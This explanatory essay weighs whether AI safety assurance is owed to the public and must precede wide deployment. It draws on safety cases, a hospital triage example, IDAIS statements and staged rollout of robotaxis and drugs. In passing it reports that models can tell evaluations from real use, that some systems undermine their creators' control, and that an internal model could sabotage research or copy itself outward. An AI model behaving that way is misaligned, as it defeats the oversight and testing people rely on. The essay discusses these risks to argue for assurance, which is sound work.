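# Whether AI safety assurance is a public good that must precede deployment at scale

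## What safety assurance is and what is in dispute

Safety assurance is the work of producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in aviation, railways, chemical plants and nuclear power. It now has to cover AI-enabled systems, meaning products and services, such as vehicles or diagnostic tools, in which an AI component affects what happens to people. People who work on the subject disagree about whether assurance is something developers owe to society, not just a technical service they perform or buy for themselves, and whether it has to be in place before a system goes into wide use.

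By September 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its driverless service to the public in 14 cities, though it was admitting riders gradually in the newest three, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Before any company runs such a service across a whole city, its maker, its passengers and the people crossing the road all have reason to ask whether it is safe, but they mean different things by the question.

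The maker needs to know which streets, speeds and weather the car can handle, how often it will fail in those conditions, and whether it will detect when it has left them. Most of this is of little use to a passenger. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) describes a gap between the safety of the driving software and the safety that users perceive, which shifted as they tried to make sense of the car's decisions. Users also worried about who would answer for an accident. Pedestrians have the least information. They are third parties, meaning people affected by the system who are not its developers, deployers or users, and they have not agreed to any terms of service. They need to know whether the car will detect a person at a dark crossing and, since they cannot check this themselves, whether somebody they have reason to trust has checked it.

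### What "safe" means

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" in *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for people who draft safety standards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". ISO and IEC add that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and they prefer the name "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

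So nothing is unconditionally safe. A taxi may be acceptably safe on dry, well-mapped streets at 25 miles an hour but not on an icy hill. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies the same idea to AI, defining safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and asks to whom the risk is unacceptable and given what other considerations. Habli regards the answers as social judgements that engineers cannot calculate, and wants the affected people or their representatives to help make them.

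Whether a system counts as safe can depend on who bears the risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, imagine that automation halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths. A city that had 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, would then have 50, 40 of them pedestrians. The cars would be safer by total deaths, but people who mostly walk would have good reason to disagree. Koopman and Widen conclude that a single total of risk cannot define safety. They propose that a system should have to satisfy a set of constraints, which may include limits on how risk falls on particular groups.

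The car industry usually uses a weaker definition of safety, "absence of unreasonable risk". In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) takes this to mean only that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled, and compares it to calling food non-toxic when the diner wanted to know if it was edible. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, lets whoever writes the safety argument define "safe". That will normally be the manufacturer, which benefits from choosing its own threshold.

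### Assurance, testing, audit and certification

Suppose engineers drive the taxi at a crash-test dummy two hundred times in dry daylight, and it stops every time. This is testing, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. The results show how the taxi responds to dummies in dry daylight, but no number of extra runs in those conditions will show whether it would stop for a child in a dark coat in the rain.

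An audit gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements set beforehand. The auditor of a taxi fleet might read maintenance records, training files for the remote staff and the log of past incidents without ever getting into a car. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. (Standards writers also call this body a "third party", which here does not mean a bystander such as a pedestrian.) If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. ISO/IEC note that neither statement is by itself a legal guarantee. A certificate also covers only the requirements in the standard, so a car certified for its brakes and airbags may still be very bad at recognising a construction worker's hand signals.

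Assurance draws on all of these activities and adds the reasoning from what engineers have observed to what the car will do in service. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) describes it as claims about a system together with the argument and evidence that support them. Engineers often set it out as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Bloomfield and Rushby, who came to AI from critical systems such as aircraft flight control, begin *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) by asking what the system is and how good it has to be, which must be settled before a test result means much. The first question is hard to answer for the taxi because the system might be only the car, or it might also include the remote operators, the mobile network that connects them, and the fire crews who have to get past a car that has stopped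 in the road.

Making a system safe is different from showing that it is safe, and BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* offers guidance on both. A car may be safe before anyone can demonstrate it, and a diligent team may compile extensive evidence about a car that is unsafe. *Position* (2026) uses the term "fragile assurance" for one form of the second problem, in which people routinely treat substitute methods that do yield information as more conclusive than they are.

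### Why a safety claim is fallible

In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) argue that to say the taxi is acceptably safe is to claim descriptive, fallible knowledge.

A safety claim is descriptive because it reports that a system meets a threshold. Kaas and Habli use the example of a lift. It is a factual claim that the cables can bear a hundred times any load the lift will carry, but a value judgement about the threshold that they ought to bear a thousand times the load. Somebody has already made that kind of judgement by the time an engineer calls the lift safe enough. Kaas and Habli concede that facts and value judgements are hard to separate in practice, since people with different values may read the same evidence differently, but they think the distinction holds in principle.

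A belief that a system is safe counts as knowledge when it is true and comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as competent reading of sound test results. This knowledge is fallible because a well-justified claim can still turn out to be false. A safety case is an informal argument, closer to what a lawyer presents in court than to a mathematical proof, and new facts can defeat it. Kaas and Habli's running example is an AI tool that predicts when a patient on a ventilator is ready to have the breathing tube removed. The claim that the tool is safe may hold in one hospital with trained staff but fail when the tool moves to another hospital or untrained staff start using it.

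Kaas and Habli then argue that safety cases for AI could not provide certainty even if they were meant to. Developers cannot fully specify what they want from a learned system, so there is a gap between what they intend and what it does. The inner workings of a large neural network are opaque even to the people who built it. Many systems operate in settings that nobody can list in advance, and general-purpose models have no particular setting. A developer can also deploy the same system in hospitals in London and Tokyo, but if its training data came only from London patients, it may systematically misjudge patients in Tokyo.

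The conclusion is sound, but the argument about AI supports it less than it first appears to, because lifts, bridges and medicines also rest on informal arguments that cannot provide certainty. Opacity and open settings weaken the justification that is available, and Kaas and Habli make this point when they remark that the number of people affected makes even fallible claims hard to establish. Demanding proof before release would be unreasonable, since no system would ever pass, but the impossibility of certainty does not excuse a developer from making a safety argument. The disagreement is about how strong the justification has to be, at what point, and who gets to judge it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, similarly treats whether a system's outputs are stable and correct as an empirical question, and how much variation to accept, who does the assessment and how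 others can challenge it as institutional questions.

### Two claims and how they come apart

The claim that developers owe assurance to society is often made using the phrase "public good", which has at least two meanings. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be prevented from using, such as street lighting. A club good can also be used by many people at once, but its owner can exclude those who do not pay, as with a subscription database. In ordinary speech, people use "public good" much more loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, found that "AI for public good" could mean anything from a set of civic tools to the justification for a funding package. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) uses the term to describe whom a system truly benefits.

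Neither meaning settles what people owe each other. A firework display is a public good in the economist's sense, but no town owes its residents one. A defendant may be owed a lawyer, even though a lawyer's time is a private good. Whether the pedestrian has a right to any part of assurance is therefore a separate question from whether that part is a public good.

A better starting point for the obligation is the externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. A robotaxi that stops in its lane when it is unsure what to do may avoid a crash but delay a fire engine, and the people waiting for the fire engine bear the risk. Koopman and Widen cite 74 San Francisco fire department reports of robotaxi interference, though nobody definitively showed that these incidents harmed anyone. Someone has to decide how much of this risk bystanders should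 bear. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) therefore treats assurance as social and ethical work as well as technical. A sceptic can reply, using Kaas and Habli's own distinction, that legislators should set the threshold and engineers can then sell the measuring like any other service. The first claim depends on whether this reply can be answered.

The second claim is that assurance must come before deployment at scale, meaning use so wide that even a rare failure happens often or reaches people everywhere. The claim allows small trials beforehand. A fault that occurs on one ride in a million would take about 27 years on average to appear in a trial of 100 rides a day, but would occur about every 20 days at Waymo's September rate in California.

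A person can accept either claim and reject the other. A city official might hold that robotaxi companies owe residents published crash data and inspectors whom the companies do not pay, but think that useful evidence comes only from cars in service, so assurance should grow with the fleet. An insurer might refuse to cover a single car until the operator has finished its safety case, but regard that document as confidential between the two of them. An argument about who should pay for assurance therefore does not show when it is due, nor does evidence that early release is dangerous show who should do the checking.

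There are broadly three views on timing. Supporters of assurance first would hold back wide deployment until the evidence justifies confidence in the system. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* takes this position on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and calls for evaluation by "trusted, independent assurers" before deployment. Supporters of staged rollout would release a system to successively larger groups and decide after each stage whether to continue, hold or withdraw. Supporters of release and correct would deploy the system, watch for harm, and address problems through updates, recalls or lawsuits. These views overlap, since a staged rollout is close to assurance first if the requirements for the first stage are strict, and is effectively release and correct if no result would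 ever stop the rollout.

The first claim, that assurance is a public good, competes with the view that assurance is a service to be sold. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) comes close to this second view. It describes assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" the trustworthiness of AI systems, and reports 524 companies in a British market worth about £1 billion in 2024, which ministers want to grow. People can hold this view without taking a position on timing, since firms can sell assurance before launch, between stages of deployment, or after a recall.

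## The case for assurance before deployment

In September 2024, computer scientists and policy experts from China and several Western countries met in Venice and asked governments to make developers show that their most capable AI models are safe before releasing them. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes a procedure as well as a principle.

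The signatories call AI safety a "global public good" because harm from advanced AI could cross borders. If a developer loses control of a model, or somebody uses it maliciously, the consequences may reach countries that had no part in building it and no say in its release. This is a global externality, and on the signatories' view a developer owes assurance even to people who will never be its customers. They also suggest that states could give AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, like the duties that doctors and lawyers already have.

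### Thresholds, safety cases and audits

The procedure depends on red lines, which mark things that no AI system should do or make possible. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the group had proposed red lines against systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. To avoid finding out only when a model crosses a red line, the Venice signatories added early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line or already over it. If the red line is giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, a threshold might be that the model can find the mistake in a failed virology experiment as often as a trained technician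 can. That skill has many legitimate uses, but a weapon-maker would need it too.

A model below every threshold would need only limited testing. The signatories think testing gives too coarse a picture to justify confidence in a model above a threshold. (Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* noted that some models can now also tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour.) The developer would therefore have to submit a "high-confidence safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Before deployment, independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims, and states could forbid deployment until independent experts had approved the case. Monitoring would continue after release and could include automatic checks that shut a model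 down if it ran in conditions the safety case did not cover.

The signatories do not specify how safe is safe enough. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the version of the statement that appeared in the magazine, asks developers to show that a design achieves "a low probability of harm". That is a different test from persuading most of a scientific field, which an argument can do without yielding a probability. As an illustration, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define unacceptable risk as an annual chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer could not confirm that figure by watching a model run. It would have to argue indirectly, for example that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action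 Summit* treats agreement on acceptable levels of risk as the foundation for any assurance of advanced AI.

The requirement may be stricter than it looks. The signatories write that the science needed to control advanced systems does not yet exist. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. If they are right, a developer whose model was well past a threshold could not make a high-confidence case, and the rule would work as a ban until research caught up. Supporters can accept this, since they think release without such a case would be reckless. But they should admit that it is a ban, and that its reach depends almost entirely on where the thresholds are set, which the signatories leave to further scientific work.

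The group's next statement came from Shanghai in July 2025. According to IDAIS, it again called for developers to provide safety assurance, with rigorous evaluations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring both before and after deployment. It also called for red lines that outsiders can verify and for research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noticed a change of tone. Earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, but in Shanghai the signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. (Concordia's chief executive was one of the signatories.)

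Verification matters to this group partly because its members come from rival countries. A Chinese official has little reason to accept an American company's word that its model is safe, and vice versa. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out what evidence a developer should produce before deployment. They would also work out how outsiders could check that evidence without seeing trade secrets or the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). Dong expects such checks to make deception harder, but not to remove politics from the technology.

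### A safety case for a hospital triage tool

The Venice signatories borrowed the safety case from older industries. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* recounts that British nuclear operators adopted it in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Regulators had previously required operators to follow fixed rules. With the safety case, the regulator set goals, and each operator chose the means that suited its plant and had to argue that it had met them. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

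The approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system. Buhl and colleagues describe a starting assumption that the system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. They also insist that the argument be about outcomes, so a developer who shows that its team followed every recommended practice still has to explain why the resulting system is safe.

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI tool in its emergency department. When a patient arrives, a nurse types in the symptoms, and the tool combines them with the patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level to suggest one of five levels of urgency. The nurse makes the final decision.

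The team starts with a claim that evidence could disprove. The claim is about patients rather than the tool's accuracy, because the hospital cares about patients. According to records, nurses working without the tool rate 5% of critically ill patients as less urgent than they really are, so the team claims that this share will be no higher when nurses use the tool.

Then it limits the claim to adults in this one department, a particular version of the software, the monitors the hospital owns now, and nurses who have completed the training. If the hospital changes any of these, it has to review the case.

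The next step is to identify the hazards, the ways in which using the tool could lead to harm. The most obvious is that the tool rates a patient's urgency too low, and someone with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is left in the waiting room. A tool that avoided this by rating nearly everyone as urgent would create another hazard, because the sickest patients would have to queue with everybody else. The same tension arises in the requirements that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* gives for a satellite system that detects wildfires. The system has to identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest, but its false alarms must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month.

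Some of the triage tool's hazards lie outside the software. A finger sensor may overstate the oxygen level of a patient with dark skin. A nurse may type only a few words about someone who speaks little English. Nurses who see a suggestion for every patient may gradually stop forming their own view.

The team then argues why the claim should hold despite these hazards. It expects the tool to rate some patients too low, but argues that nurses will correct enough of these suggestions because they can see the patient. For patients with dark skin, nurses will confirm a borderline oxygen reading with a blood test. If a child arrives, the tool will give no suggestion and the nurse will work without it. This last step matters because a safety case must also cover what happens when the system is used outside its intended context.

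The team runs a supervised trial. A second nurse, who cannot see the tool's suggestion, also rates every patient, and staff act on whichever rating is more urgent. Among 500 critically ill patients, the tool rates 40 (8%) too low. The nurses using it correct 20 of those and make no new mistakes, so 20 patients (4%) are still rated too low. Nurses using the tool do better than they did before they had it, although the tool alone does worse.

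This result depends on the nurses correcting at least 15 of the 40 bad suggestions. On a night shift, tired staff might correct only 10. Then 30 of the 500 patients (6%) would have too low a rating, and the tool would have made the department more dangerous despite having passed its trial.

A safety case should end by stating doubts like this one. Another is that 20 misses in 500 are compatible with a true rate between about 2.6% and 6.1%, so the trial has not ruled out that the tool makes things worse. To rule that out, the team would need nearly four times as many critically ill patients, even if the rate stayed at 4%. Nurses may also be more alert during a trial than after a year of relying on the tool. The York researchers who developed the BIG argument use small black squares on their diagrams to mark the steps where such doubts arise. Each square leads to a separate argument about how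 far to trust that step, such as one explaining why the team believes it has found all the hazards.

An independent reviewer then reads the case, and the hospital's board decides. It might allow the tool on day shifts only, pay for a larger trial, or refuse the tool. Any of these decisions would be better than one based on the 8% figure or a supplier's brochure.

The York researchers also describe a real system whose design changed because of this kind of reasoning. The system learned from patient data to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for people with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm, so the researchers checked how often the system would recommend one. It did so in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. The researchers reduced the system's rate to 8% by changing the information it used and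 adding a penalty for large dose changes during training. That is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and because it measures only recommendations, it does not show whether patients would do better. But the researchers found the hazard by looking for it in records, so no patient had to receive a dangerous dose for them to discover it.

There is much less evidence that safety cases generally reduce accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* concedes that industries mostly adopt them because they seem sensible, and that they can turn into paperwork. A review found that this had happened to the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who argue that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and hard to review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but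 they also earn their living from this work. The triage example supports the more modest claim that writing the argument down lets a competent reader see what it depends on, such as nurses being alert at four in the morning, though the hospital gains little if no such person reads it.

### Why safety engineers look beyond the model

The 4% in the triage trial came from the nurses and the tool together, so the company that built the model could not have found it by testing the model alone, however thoroughly. Safety engineers treat this as a general principle, and Dobbe (2025) uses it in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* to criticise the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts, chaired by Bengio.

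The report defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, objects that this describes the reliability of a component, whereas safety is a property of everything that acts together when the system is in use, including the operators, their instructions and the organisation that employs them. Dobbe draws on Nancy Leveson, an engineer and pioneer of system safety, who has long argued that people confuse reliability with safety.

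High reliability does not guarantee safety. Dobbe gives the example of facial recognition, which may work perfectly for someone who wants to persecute a minority. Safety also doesn't always require high reliability. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but pilots get fresh measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes, so a bad forecast rarely leads to an accident. Similarly, the triage tool's mistakes should rarely lead to harm as long as the nurses keep checking it.

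Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Since a general-purpose model has no fixed setting, nobody can state what safety would require of it. Filters and extra training added afterwards may make its outputs more reliable but cannot support a claim that the model is safe. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe prefers a simpler model that engineers can analyse. On this view, a hospital would choose a small program that scores vital signs over a general-purpose chatbot.

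Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who works on design informatics, reach a similar position from past failures. Their *A shrinking path to safety*, written for the Edinburgh Futures Institute shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, criticised the British government for planning to make AI safe mainly by hiring technical experts. Car engineers had designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, the finger sensors that measure oxygen, were less accurate on darker skin and routinely missed dangerously low levels during the COVID pandemic. Vallor and Luger blame both failures on too narrow a range of expertise, and they want officials who call a system "low risk" to say for whom the risk is low.

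These examples are good evidence that assurance has to involve more than engineers. They are weaker evidence for assurance before deployment, because crash-testing took place before use and still missed the harm to women. Anyone who calls for assurance before deployment has to specify what it must cover. Otherwise, a developer can meet the demand by testing only on the people who are easiest to test.

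Dobbe and the Venice signatories both want more than testing, but their positions are in tension. The Venice thresholds concern what a model can do wherever it is used, while Dobbe holds that a claim about a model in isolation is not a safety claim. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded) offers a way to keep both. Some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. The York researchers would have developers show with high confidence that a model does not exhibit them, without calling the model "safe" on that account. Whoever puts the model into a product then assesses the risk in that setting. An overarching ethical argument addresses how benefits and risks fall on different people, and must show, among other things, that no group bears risk from the system without benefiting from it.

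It seems better to divide assurance between a model's developer and the hospital that uses the model. The hospital cannot find out whether a general-purpose model would help someone make a pathogen, and the developer cannot find out how tired the hospital's nurses are. Each therefore has to supply its own part of the assurance before its own release.

A sceptic may answer that if safety depends so heavily on how people work with a system, they will have to start using it before anyone can assess it. The York researchers give a partial reply in their account of intensive care. Hospital procedure says that nurses should have a written prescription before they give a drug through a drip, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would block this. Researchers learned about the practice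 by studying how the unit worked before any automation. That method cannot reveal habits that do not exist yet, such as the trust that nurses will place in a tool after a year. The safety case therefore has to change as evidence comes in from use, and the York researchers expect it to.

### The history of steam boilers

Leveson's best-known historical argument for getting safety knowledge early is in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994), which compares the software of its day with the steam engines of the early nineteenth century. James Watt had used low-pressure steam and opposed high pressure as too dangerous. After his main patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States developed high-pressure engines, which were smaller and more powerful for their weight. These engines spread quickly to mines, factories and boats.

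Engineers knew how to build steam engines well before they understood why boilers burst. They knew little about how iron weakens under heat and pressure, and boiler-making lagged behind engine-building. Explosions on American steamboats killed more than two thousand people between 1816 and 1848. In the 1830s, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute to investigate the explosions through experiments on boilers. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 but did not pass an effective one, with proper inspection, until 1852. Leveson argued that software engineers were in a similar position, building systems whose power had outgrown the understanding needed to make them safe.

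A defender of early release can argue from the same history that safety knowledge comes from accidents. Steam power made countries richer, and the explosions persuaded Congress to pay for research. The safety cases in nuclear power, oil and rail also followed disasters.

That is true of the political will but much less so of the knowledge. The Franklin Institute's members learned about boilers by experimenting on them without passengers on board. They could have done much of this work twenty years earlier if anyone had paid for it or required it. The strongest lesson from steam is that this research could have come first but didn't, because nobody selling engines had to wait for it. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how much researchers can learn without wide deployment, which the history of boilers does not show. But AI safety research also seems to be lagging behind deployment.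 The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports that revenues from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year and that safety incidents now affect millions of users. Its purpose is to get governments and companies to invest in safety research that can keep up.

### Whether drug-style approval fits AI

People who want assurance before deployment often point to medicines, which a company may not sell until a regulator has accepted its trials. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the developer must carry out a minimum amount of experimentation and the government's licence depends on the results. They doubt that a simple version of this system would suit frontier AI.

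One difficulty is defining the product. A drug's molecule stays the same, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions every week, and it is unclear when it becomes a different product that needs a new licence. A second difficulty is that nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might hurt people, or assign probabilities to them, whereas those who design a drug trial know roughly what to measure. The risks can also spread from one person or system to another, while a drug's side effects mostly affect only the patient who took it. Finally, responsibility for an AI system is divided among the company that trained the model, those who adapted it and those who deployed it, so there may be no single applicant for the regulator to question.

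A safety case can account for a product that keeps changing. In the sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer allows in advance for a year of expected improvements from better prompting and surrounding software, and for further training that uses up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. If the model goes beyond either allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The figures are only illustrative, but a regulator could enforce a rule of this kind. Where responsibility is spread across several companies, the York approach uses separate but connected arguments, so that each company answers for the part it controls.

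The uncertainty about harms is harder to answer. A safety case cannot address a harm that nobody has thought of. Drug regulators have this problem too, but they can compare deaths in the group that took the drug with deaths in the group that did not. A frontier model in general release has no such comparison group. The flexibility of safety cases is also a weakness, because the reviewer has to judge an argument that the developer designed, about hazards that the developer chose. An FDA reviewer, by contrast, compares a company's results with a trial plan that the agency has often discussed with the company beforehand.

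Carpenter and Ezell expect that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles to approval, which they do not reject in principle. Their objections are strong against copying the FDA for frontier models, but much weaker against requiring assurance before deployment for the triage tool, which has a definite use, hazards that clinicians can identify, and a hospital that can refuse it. Existing law already requires some AI products to get official permission before sale.

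### Risk before release

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a check just before release comes too late. A powerful AI model can put the public at risk as soon as it exists. By contrast, testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they don't endanger the public while they sit unsold in a warehouse.

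METR describes several ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Thieves might steal the weights and use the model without the developer's safeguards. Employees might misuse a model that the company has told nobody about. The model itself might pursue goals that its developers did not intend, and sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers while the company is still using it internally. A test that comes after months of internal use cannot prevent harm during those months. Theft is a particular worry because somebody can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if it stops work on the model or withdraws it from the public.

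METR compares frontier models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments demand strict security long before deployment. It wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training, secure the weights, test for dangerous capabilities before staff use the model widely, and tell the public how they will make these decisions. It still supports testing before public deployment, which it calls "likely a necessary measure".

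Some developers now share part of this concern. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and Thinking Machines signed a letter about using AI to automate AI research. They warned that progress could outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that the tools for slowing such work did not yet exist, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Most of this work would take place inside companies, before there was any product to approve.

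METR's argument is a serious objection to any rule that treats an unreleased model as harmless. It is a weaker objection to IDAIS's Venice statement, which allows for states to require independent approval of a safety case before "further training or deployment" once a model has passed an early-warning threshold. The signatories also want developers to register their models, and propose tripwires and contingency plans. These measures still leave a gap, because a capability threshold can catch a model only after someone has trained it far enough to have the relevant capabilities.

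Closing the gap would mean asking for a safety argument before training starts, when there is no model to test. The developer could offer forecasts from smaller models, but most of its case would have to rest on its precautions, such as who can access the weights, how it monitors the model's behavior, and what result would make it stop. Inspectors can check much of this in advance, as they do at a laboratory before any viruses arrive. The developer could add test results from the model itself before staff use it widely, and evidence about its expected users and the safeguards around them before public release.

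## The case for staged rollout

No work before launch could settle how much nurses would trust the hospital triage tool after a year of using it, so its safety case left that question open. Supporters of staged rollout think most AI-enabled systems have similar open questions, because people change their habits around a new system and attackers look for ways to misuse it. A robotaxi will encounter fire hoses, street parties and drivers who have learned that it always gives way. Some of these hazards don't exist until the system is in use, so delaying launch would not reveal them. Supporters would therefore expand a system's use only as fast as evidence about it accumulates.

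A well-known drug trial exposed a hazard that earlier tests had missed. In March 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within a day all six were seriously ill and their organs began to fail, though all survived. Their immune cells had reacted to the drug in a way that the monkeys' cells had not. Staging limited the harm to six people, but staff gave the doses only minutes apart. If they had treated one man and waited until the next day, only he would have fallen ill. European regulators now expect first trials in humans to leave such a gap.

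### How a stage gate works

A gate is the decision at the end of a stage, and most of the work is setting its terms before the results are known.

The hospital could first use the triage tool on day shifts in one department, with a second nurse still rating every patient. Night shifts could follow, then four more hospitals, then forty. Each stage should add a condition that might cause errors, such as tired staff or patients who speak other languages, because the team would learn much less from a larger number of similar patients.

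Few patients are critically ill, so the share of them whom staff rate too low changes slowly, and the team needs an earlier warning. It can track how often nurses correct the tool when it rates a patient too low. In the trial, they did so half the time. If that rate falls towards three-eighths, the tool is close to making the department more dangerous, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

The team might stop expanding the rollout if the share falls below 45% in any month, and return to the previous stage if it falls below 37.5%. A single event should also be enough to act on. For example, if someone dies of sepsis in the waiting room after the tool and the nurse both called the case minor, the hospital should suspend the tool that day and investigate, without first asking whether one death is statistically significant.

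The supplier earns more with every hospital that joins, and the manager who championed the tool has a reputation to protect, so neither should have the final say. The triggers also need to be in writing from the start, because after a year of investment almost any bad result can look like bad luck.

A hospital can withdraw the tool only if it can still triage patients without it. If it cut its triage staff when the tool arrived, or if its newer nurses have never rated a patient unaided, switching the tool off would also put patients at risk. The hospital therefore has to maintain that ability, which costs money and makes the tool look less worthwhile.

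Statistics can determine how many patients a stage needs, but the stage's length also matters. Three months is long enough to notice missed sepsis, which shows within days, but not a gradual decline in nurses' ability to judge for themselves. A system can pass every gate and still have a hazard that takes longer to appear than any stage lasted.

### Drug trials, driving permits and sandboxes

Existing schemes fill in these terms very differently.

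| Design | Who takes part | What can trigger a halt | Who decides | How withdrawal works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Volunteers, from dozens to thousands | Serious side effects, or results beyond limits in the trial plan | Regulator, ethics committee and independent monitoring board | Doctors stop the drug and follow up the volunteers |
| California's driverless permits | Cars, on approved streets and at approved hours | Crashes, false statements or unreasonable risk | Two state agencies | The agency suspends the permit |
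| Financial sandboxes | A capped number of customers | A breach of the agreed test plan | Financial regulator | The firm follows an exit plan for its customers |
| Restricted AI releases | Partners whom the developer picks | Often nothing fixed in advance | Mostly the developer | The developer cuts off access, if it still holds the only copies |

Clinical trials have the strictest gates. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks mainly for a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 tests it on roughly 300 to 3,000. The agency estimates that about 70% of drugs get past phase 1, a third of those get past phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those that remain get past phase 3. On those figures, about six drugs in a hundred pass all three. Monitoring continues after approval, in phase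 4, because a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will probably not show up among 3,000.

California introduced driverless cars in stages. Under rules from 2018, a company needed one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, then a second to test without one, and a third to deploy. The state's Public Utilities Commission decided separately whether the company could carry passengers and charge them. In June 2022, the commission let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco with up to 30 cars, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023, it let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. About ten weeks later, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

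The limits on streets, speed and weather were sensible, since they kept the cars where a mistake would do the least damage. The requirements for moving to the next stage were weaker than those in a drug trial. Companies reported crashes and how often the safety driver or the software ended automated driving during tests, but the rules set no maximum failure rate. Companies largely certified their own cars as ready. A company could also lower its count of interventions by telling its drivers to intervene less or by testing on easier roads.

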